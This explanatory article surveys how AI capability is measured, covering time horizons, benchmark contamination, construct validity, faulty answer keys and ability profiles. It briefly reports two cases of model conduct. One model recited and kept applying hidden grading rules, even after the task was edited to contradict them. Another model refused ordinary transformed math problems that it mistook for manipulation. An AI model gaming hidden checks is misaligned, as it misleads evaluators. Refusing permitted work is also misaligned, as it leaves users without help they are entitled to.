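*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, August 2026) checked this prediction against newer models. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the 80% horizon was about 0.3 times the 50% horizon, as Ord's theory predicts. The ratio was only about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, which had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and 0.04 for people. Ratios below 0.32 suggest that the hazard rate declines as a task continues. Ord changed his mind and concluded in 2026 that agents' hazard rates probably decline.

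A more general curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), allows for this. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and declines if κ is less than 1. The table shows what each ratio implies for a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Ratio of 80% to 50% horizon | κ | 80% horizon | Success on 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (constant hazard) | 1 | 5.2 hours | 25% |
| 0.2 (GPT-4 to Mythos) | 0.70 | 3.2 hours | 32% |
| 0.04 (people) | 0.35 | 38 minutes | 41% |

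Mineault and colleagues regard the lower ratio as an improvement because success declines more slowly on very long tasks. But for a given 50% horizon, a lower ratio also means that the model reaches 80% success only on shorter tasks. Someone who needs dependable results would prefer the curve in the top row.

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon has stayed at about 0.2 while the 50% horizon has grown 240-fold, from four minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Mythos. The 80% horizon must have grown about as much, from under a minute to around three hours. Newer models are therefore much more reliable on a task of any fixed length.

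### Does the risk really fall during a task?

Zhao shows that a time-horizon curve cannot settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. If every task had the same hazard, these figures would imply a 27% risk of failure in the first hour, about 15% an hour over the next three, and about 5% an hour after that. Yet the hourly risk on each task is constant. The overall risk falls because the agent fails most of the hard tasks within the first few hours, so later failures come mostly from the easy tasks, where the risk is lower.

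For recent models, the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. When the ratio is that low, the type of curve METR uses is compatible with a hazard that rises, falls or stays constant within each task.

Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs of the same task, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. A 50% horizon therefore reflects which tasks an agent can do more than its luck on any one of them. Astra's errors were similarly concentrated in certain families.

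If the hazard is constant, four runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a four-hour task. Requiring four successes in four runs should then shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of four, whatever the mixture of tasks. Merlet Echavarría, whose analysis of METR's data Zhao cites, found that it shortens by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 on average. In Zhao's model, a factor below four means that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord, and Mineault and colleagues, concluded.

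Zhao's result depends on the hard-to-check assumption that the first hour of a long task is as difficult as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this on chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such problems eight times each at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. For another open model, gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

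The assumption therefore failed for both models. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have caused much of the drop, so part of the problem may be finding the right number. Software tasks are very different from these chains, and it is still unclear whether an agent's risk rises or falls as it works on them.

### Horizons beyond METR's tasks

The time a person needs for a task is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

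Time horizons also depend on having a way to check success. METR's November update added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those requiring judgment, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

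Work inside AI companies may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on internal work with estimates for the same models based on METR's data. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But METR did not measure the estimated horizons directly. They were extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, which may account for some of the difference. The companies' tasks and standards for success may also differ from METR's. Even so, a company that wants to give a model a day's work should measure how often the model succeeds on the company's own tasks.

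## Whether benchmark scores measure the ability they are named after

A company that tests a model on its own invoices learns how well the model handles them, but people who quote benchmark scores usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that a model can reason or understands medicine. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to test traits they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

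### What a medical exam score can support

Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions on a medical licensing exam correctly. Someone might conclude that it would do about as well on similar questions, or that it has medical skill. The first conclusion requires only that the answer key is correct, that the model had not seen the questions before, and that the new questions are of the same kind.

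Concluding that a model has medical skill requires much more evidence. The exam has to cover all the important parts of medicine (what psychologists call *content validity*). A written exam leaves out examining a patient, for example, or noticing that a patient's account is incomplete. Models with higher scores should also do better in real clinical work (*predictive validity*). Their scores should track other measures of medical skill (*convergent validity*), but not unrelated abilities such as skill at multiple-choice tests (*discriminant validity*).

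An accurate answer key is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports only one faulty question, which was missing its photograph, among the professional medicine questions of MMLU, the older benchmark on which accuracy now exceeds 90%. But those questions come from published samples of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, so they may have been in a model's training data.

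### Questions seen in training

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to detect this problem, called *contamination*. The researchers gave four Chinese base models a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let each model keep writing after it answered. They counted another test question as leaked if it was not in the prompt but the model wrote it out in full, with its options and correct answer.

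Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and even copied a misspelling of "example" as "examble". It also reproduced 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
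|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, and its score on HumanEval alone fell from 100% to 3.7%. The lower score may understate how many problems it could solve unaided, because it might have solved many of the leaked ones that way, but nobody can tell from this benchmark. The method can also miss questions that a model has seen but does not recite.

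Released models show signs of the same problem. The researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro for a harmonisation in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it included the four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. Textbooks give typical vocal ranges, so the model may have guessed well in this case. But an automated judge found that it stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. The researchers were replicating a study by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, who also found that the newer model kept applying a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it.

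Contamination does less harm to comparisons if all the models have seen the same questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) ranked 47 older public models on four benchmarks, using the original questions and then reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method did detect contamination in copies of Llama 2 that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those copies scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the reworded version, after adjustment for any difference in difficulty.

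Rankings can thus remain reliable when contamination affects all models about equally. This helps a buyer who is comparing models, but not someone who wants to know whether a model would answer 95% of new medical questions correctly. ERNIE's fall suggests that one heavily contaminated model can still distort a ranking.

### Small changes to the question

A model that understands a problem should still solve it when the names and numbers change. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark they made by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and producing 50 versions of each. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

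Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found weaker evidence for this effect when they repeated the experiment with 20 of the original models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and for five of those the effect disappeared under all four of the other prompt formats they tried. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, so some of the extra errors may have been arithmetic mistakes.

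Newer models lose little accuracy on GSM-Symbolic. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and settings, including GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort. They also had language models rewrite the story behind each problem while keeping its numbers and answer, so a spreading plague might become a spreading rumour. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original GSM8K, in percentage points.

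| Version of the problems | GPT-5 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | −1.3 | −2.4 |
| New story | −2.6 | −4.0 |
| New names, numbers and story | −7.6 | −8.3 |

Some rewrites are harder, so unfamiliar wording explains only part of the larger losses. In one version of a shopping problem the customer has $11 left, while in another she has 1% of her money left, which adds a calculation.

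Singh and colleagues also found some evidence of memorisation. A few rewrites had changed the numbers by mistake, so the listed answer was no longer right. Models sometimes gave the listed answer anyway, presumably because they remembered it from the original problem.

Even drastic changes to the text of problems had little effect on the scores of some leading models of early 2026. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) transformed problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or mixing in a second problem. They told the models how to undo nearly every change. On average, GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while the score of Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, fell by 47%.

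Changing the substance of a task may lower scores more than rewording it does. *Benchleaking* used 89 software tasks in which other testers had altered the requirements or the starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are much larger than those of current models on reworded school mathematics, though the altered tasks may be somewhat harder.

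A model that copes with rewording may still do poorly on problems with an impossible premise. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four small or older models, including o4-mini, on such problems. All four did poorly because they tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility.

### Shortcuts in the questions

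Some tests contain patterns that give away their answers. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a much better surgeon than Maria, and the test-taker must decide which of them always gets the easier cases in one sentence and the harder cases in the other. Anyone who spots the pattern and knows one answer can give the other without reasoning about surgeons.

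Language models can pick up this pattern. In the *Benchleaking* experiment, each of the four base models wrote out 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande's test questions with the right answers, including two that reproduced almost nothing from most other benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the pairing and do not count it as contamination. Their experiment does not show how many points the shortcut adds to a normal score.

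New questions can also contain patterns that help models guess. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to guess a hidden part of each test item. The models guessed correctly less often on newly written questions than on established benchmarks, but they still got some right, and the researchers suspect that regularities in the answer options helped.

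### Questions chosen because models fail them

Test designers often discard questions that are easy for models, as Kelly and colleagues did for Humanity's First Exam, their set of elementary questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a separate and older benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, used a similar filter. Under the instructions in the original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reviewers had to discard any exact-answer question that a model had answered correctly. The low scores at its launch therefore partly resulted from how its makers chose the questions.

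The rewritten school problems show how strong this effect can be. Singh and colleagues gave each rewrite to three models that were not part of the main test, then removed many of the rewrites on which all three agreed. With this usual filter, average accuracy on the hardest set of rewrites was 13.5% lower than on the originals. With the strictest filter, which removed all such rewrites, the average drop was about 28%. Filtering with other models can still lower the tested models' scores because different models tend to find the same questions hard.

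### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers deal with such problems. They started from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences, nearly all between 2020 and 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to remove the clearly irrelevant ones. Then 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

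Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area:

- **Definitions.** About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, means different things to different people.
- **Tasks.** Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 38% took questions from human exams or other existing sources.
- **Statistics.** Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
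- **Justification.** Just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Questions borrowed for a benchmark can have features that suit their original purpose but not the new one. The AIME math contest bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle larger numbers.

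The review is limited because it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at a conference, and because most papers had only one main reviewer. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, apart from contamination, but question whether its scores can support claims about logical reasoning as a whole.

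### Potemkin understanding

Exams work for people partly because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that the same questions may not expose a model's mistakes.

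They treat an *interpretation* of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S with this property:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must therefore understand the concept. The same holds for models if all their possible interpretations, F_l, are also possible for people, F_h. If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress visitors.

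To test whether AI models can apply the concepts they define, researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, the models misclassified examples 27.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and failed 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked about its own poem, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

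In another experiment, the models produced examples of a concept and later judged whether those examples fitted it. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. This suggests some of the errors came from inconsistency rather than a stable but mistaken idea of the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that no person who understood the concept would make, but they report no human scores on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether people who can define these concepts would do much better. Some of the psychology questions asked whether Reddit posts showed a particular bias, and a person who can define the sunk cost fallacy might misjudge some of those too. Defining a concept is also a weak test of understanding, since most exams ask for more. When the researchers also required several correct classifications, later answers improved only modestly. All the models date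 from 2024 or early 2025, so error rates may be much lower now.

The theory doesn't depend on those rates. A model that scores 95% on a fair sample of medical exam questions should still score about 95% on another, but the theory casts doubt on inferring medical skill from that score. Examiners don't ask candidates to count the tablets in a photograph, because anyone who has got through medical school can do it. A model may have learned to answer the exam questions without acquiring the skills that examiners assume candidates have.

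### Why low scores need checking too

A model can have the ability being tested and still give a wrong answer. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. A competent model can perform poorly because the instructions are confusing, the answer format is awkward or the question is faulty. Memorised answers can also produce good performance without competence.

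Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on Golikov and colleagues' transformed problems, but the researchers found that it had refused to attempt most of the problems that involved rearranged symbols. They suspect that its safety filters flagged the strange text as an attempt to manipulate the model. A refusal is still a failure for a user who needs an answer, but it doesn't show whether Claude had the mathematical ability to solve the problem. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its length limit before finishing.

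Other failures come from the test. Some benchmarks ask coding agents to make software run faster and compare the result with an official solution. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports reruns of the official solutions for three such benchmarks on four cloud machines. In one benchmark, SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 tasks met the original standard for a valid task in every rerun.

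Humanity's Last Exam was especially vulnerable to faulty questions because its makers discarded questions when models' answers matched the key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key, and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. Discarding the questions with matching answers leaves 190 sound questions. It also leaves nearly all 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

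Later checks found many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores.

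They then compared models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions:

| Model | Original exam | Revised exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on those questions and 10 points overall. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about a quarter of the text-only exam. Its calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28, so much of its apparent overconfidence had come from errors in the answer key.

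The revised scores may be slightly too high. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when they looked for errors and proposed corrections, although experts made the final decisions. If those answers swayed the experts, some corrections will favour the models. The researchers also work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of the models they tested, but its score rose by 8.2 points, about as much as the others.

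As in Xiao and Cheng's study of contamination, the ranking hardly changed. The revision broke a tie but otherwise kept the seven models with published results in the same order. A buyer would have chosen the same model with either version, but someone using the original exam to judge how close the models were to expert knowledge would have underestimated each by 8 to 12 percentage points.

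## Whether failures can be predicted from a profile of abilities

Users can't tell from an exam score, even a corrected one, which questions a model will get wrong. Suppose a company has 1,000 invoices to process each week and can choose between two models. Model A reads 85% of them correctly and fails on all the handwritten ones. Model B reads 95% correctly, but nobody can find a pattern in its errors. Model A saves more work, despite being less accurate, because the company can give the 150 handwritten invoices to its staff and leave the other 850 to the model. With Model B, staff have to check all 1,000 invoices or let about 50 errors through.

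Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, argue that organisations should worry more about whether they can predict a system's failures than about how often it fails. They compare a model to a high jumper. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three, but if we know only that she has cleared 85% of her jumps, we can't predict much, because we don't know how high the bars were.

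Testers understand a model well if they can use its past results to predict where it will succeed and fail on new tasks, even if its abilities are uneven. A high average score doesn't show that they understand it, because its failures may still be unpredictable.

### What the jaggedness index measures

The worked example that Morris and colleagues gave for their jaggedness index starts from these scores, with the distance from the human average, in standard deviations, in brackets:

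| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (1.99) | 14.25 (2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (−1.02) | 75% (0.47) |

The index is the standard deviation of the bracketed values. With only two tasks, it equals half the difference between the two values, which is 1.50 for the older model and 0.91 for the newer one.

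Part of this fall comes from the tests, because a perfect score in mathematics would be only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average. Gemini 3 Pro therefore had little room to improve in mathematics but plenty on the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, even though it had shown no weakness on either.

The index also depends on which people provide the baseline. The mathematics average comes from contestants, who are much better at the subject than most adults. Suppose adults in general averaged 1 point out of 15, with a standard deviation of 1. Both models would then be more than 12 standard deviations above the average, and the suggested cap would reduce both figures to 3. The index would rise to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, even though neither model's abilities had changed.

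Adding tasks can change the index just as much. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took ten more tests and scored 2 standard deviations above people on each, its index would drop from 1.50 to about 0.83, but it would be as bad at visual puzzles as before. Morris and colleagues discuss choosing tasks by mental ability, by practical skill, or by what people actually use AI for. Psychologists' lists of mental abilities have ten to twenty main categories, while one European list of work skills has about 14,000, so a model could be smooth by one list and jagged by another.

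The index would not measure predictability even if the tasks were well chosen. Model A could have a high index because it reads handwriting poorly, yet its failures are easy to foresee. A model that beats the average person by the same margin on every test has an index of zero, but users may not know which questions in each test it will get wrong. The separate scores are more useful than the index for predicting failures, but only on tasks that resemble the ones tested.

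### Rating questions by what they demand

To predict results on unfamiliar tasks, a tester needs to describe tasks and models in the same terms. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for this purpose. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to complete it, since either can make any question harder.

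Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. In one classic question, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and does not see Anne move it to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and examples for each level. Five people rated a sample and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with theirs, averaging 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

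Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. To stop other demands from distorting the result, they used only questions rated no higher on any other scale than on the one being measured. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for this estimate. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

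Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can explain a failure as well as predict it. A model with an ability of 2 in logic and 4 in science will probably fail a question that demands 4 in logic and 1 in science, because its logic is too weak. The comparison can also reconcile conflicting reports about whether models can reason. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, notes that one model can score above 90% on some "reasoning" tests and below 15% on others because the tests demand very different levels of ability.

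### How well the ratings predict success

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The program's only inputs were the 18 ratings and the chance that a guess would be wrong. For comparison, they fine-tuned a small language model to make the same predictions from the text of the question.

Two measures show how good the predictions were. One is *AUROC*. If one question is drawn at random from those the model answered correctly and another from those it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the program gave the first a higher probability of success. A benchmark average assigns every question the same probability, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The other measure is calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and actual rates of success. The table gives averages that count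 the more accurate models more heavily.

| Questions | AUROC, ratings | AUROC, fine-tuned model | Calibration error, ratings | Calibration error, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.1 points | 4.3 points |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2.2 points | 7.5 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 3.7 points | 12.1 points |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model's at separating successes from failures. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar, and the probabilities they gave were more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

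Microsoft describes the predictions as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The preprint reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks, so the 88% is probably an AUROC rather than the share of predictions that were correct. That share would be hard to interpret because a model's high success rate can inflate it. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted success would be right 84% of the time and miss every failure.

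These results are good evidence that many failures are predictable and that part of the apparent randomness comes from poor descriptions of the tasks. But the predictions were weaker for the strongest model in the study, o1, on unfamiliar tasks, where users would need them most. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks had too few extremely hard questions to show where the strongest models fail, and left many combinations of demands untested.

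Today's best models are far stronger than o1, so the scales would probably need harder questions and higher levels to separate these models' successes from their failures. The researchers propose extending them to level 10. The scales also cover only text, so they could not have predicted that models would miscount coffee mugs in a picture.

### Matching models to jobs

Companies seldom have a large set of their own tasks ready to rate. Prunty and colleagues therefore asked employees what their work requires, and used answers from 410 people in six kinds of job, from warehouse work to programming. Each person chose the five most important activities in their role. For each activity, they imagined building a "robot helper" and divided 100 points among the five mental abilities the helper would need most.

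The researchers also estimated the abilities of six Google and OpenAI models from their answers to benchmark questions. They began with 18 abilities but dropped two because two language models had rated how much each question demanded each ability, and their ratings for those two did not agree. They merged the remaining 16 into eight groups because questions that demanded one ability often demanded several others. The final set had 19,535 questions.

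All six models had profiles of a similar shape. They were strong in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weak in planning, reasoning about objects and tracking objects that are out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead in planning, with a level of 4.25 compared with 2.37 for the next-best model. Employees gave planning a high weight in nearly every activity, so this difference could matter in many jobs.

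Comparing models on one ability is safer than comparing different abilities, because the researchers defined the levels separately for each ability. A 4 in memory and a 4 in planning may not be equally demanding. The researchers also had no independent measure of the models' true abilities to check the estimates against. To test the method, they simulated 20 models with known abilities and recovered their relative strengths with a correlation of 0.92. However, the simulated models followed the method's assumptions, and real models may not.

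Prunty and colleagues combine the two sets of results into a suitability score, an average of a model's abilities weighted by their importance to the activity. This average can hide a serious weakness. If a job depends equally on two abilities, a model with levels of 4 and 0 gets the same score as one with levels of 2 and 2, though the first may be unable to do half the work. The formula has a setting that gives weak abilities more weight, but the researchers did not use it for their main results.

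Prunty and colleagues recommend using the score to decide which tasks to try first, then running a pilot. The score isn't a probability of success and, unlike their own high-jump example, it doesn't show whether a model's ability is high enough for a task.

### Can models predict their own failures?

If a model could predict its own likely failures, users would not need to rate every task in advance. Developers often ask models to rate their confidence, but these ratings tend to be too high. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether other self-ratings predict failure better. They gave 12 models 38 tasks in areas such as coding, science and social understanding. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, effort, ability and understanding from 1 to 10, along with three emotional qualities, such as how pleasant the task was.

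Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, each model's best rating had a higher AUROC than confidence, by an average of 0.07 for the three proprietary models and 0.09 for the nine open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each model's best rating after seeing the results. The emotional ratings helped little.

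Effort ratings predicted failure best on problems that needed several steps of reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings more often did best on factual recall. A model can recall a wrong date with no more effort than a right one, which may explain why effort was less useful for recall. Overall, failures of recall were easier to predict than failures of reasoning.

A rating given after the answer can warn the user but can't stop the model from answering. In another experiment, the researchers therefore let models abstain and asked some of them to consider their confidence, effort and ability before deciding whether to answer. The table shows the share of attempted questions that four of the models answered correctly on the harder tasks.

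| Model | Had to answer | Could abstain | Considered effort first | Considered all three first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 53.2% |

Claude improved the most, but it was still wrong on more than half the questions it attempted. Gemini hardly improved, even though its ratings helped separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap in smaller models, whose internal activity contained more information about when to abstain than the models used. A company could narrow this gap by setting its own cut-off for the ratings instead of letting the model decide whether to answer.

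A model may have learned only that certain kinds of question are hard, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not claim that the models examine their own thinking. But the ratings remained useful after the researchers controlled for an outside estimate of each task's difficulty, and larger models' effort ratings were lower on the same tasks, so the ratings probably reflect something about the model as well as the question. Still, a rating based mostly on familiar kinds of question could mislead users when they ask a new kind.

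### Why an average can mislead a user

Even a perfect measure of average performance could be a poor guide for a particular user. The economist Joshua Gans built a mathematical model to show why. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places all possible tasks along a line and assumes that an AI system knows the right answers only at scattered points. Between two known points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line from one to the other. If the known points are at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error at a task *x* between them is

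σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6, so longer gaps have a larger average error.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans. Weighted by distance walked, the average span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who considers spans of up to 6 metres safe would wrongly accept the bridge based on the 5-metre average.

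In general, when a user's tasks are spread evenly along the line, the user's average error is 1 + CV² times the average error on a benchmark that weights every gap equally. CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 0.6, so the factor is 1.36. If the known points are scattered at random, CV is 1 and the user's average error is twice the benchmark's.

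Adding known points at random makes the gaps smaller but no more even. With twice as many pylons, the bridge would have spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the walker would still walk 80% of the distance on the longer ones. This could be why surprising failures persist as average scores improve. However, developers don't add knowledge at random. They can look for the worst gaps and fill those first, and Gans finds that this becomes more worthwhile, relative to adding knowledge everywhere, as a system improves.

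Knowing where an AI system is likely to fail is valuable in itself, because users can then choose when to rely on it. Suppose a user would just break even by relying on the system for every task. By Gans's formula, the same user would gain about a third of the value of a perfect system by relying on it only where its expected error was low enough. But users need experience to learn which tasks those are, and Gans shows that this learning can be slow when tasks differ in many ways.

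The factor of two depends on strong assumptions. Real benchmarks do not sample one question from each gap, and users' tasks are not spread evenly. Benchmarks that keep only questions that models fail, such as Humanity's Last Exam, probably make systems look worse than they are in ordinary use. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a later version of the work, states the central point more generally: an organisation will see more errors than the benchmark suggests if it mostly uses the system for the tasks it handles worst.

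We can express this with error rates. Let eᵢ be the system's error rate on tasks of type *i*, wᵢ the share of such tasks in an organisation's work, and bᵢ their share in the benchmark. Then

organisation's error rate − benchmark's error rate = Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ) × eᵢ

Suppose two systems take a benchmark with equal numbers of letters to draft, contracts to summarise and charts to read. A law firm's work is 70% letters, 20% contracts and 10% charts, while a research company's is 10% letters, 20% contracts and 70% charts.

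| Error rate | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 2% | 12% |
| Contracts | 4% | 12% |
| Charts | 24% | 12% |
| Benchmark average | 10% | 12% |
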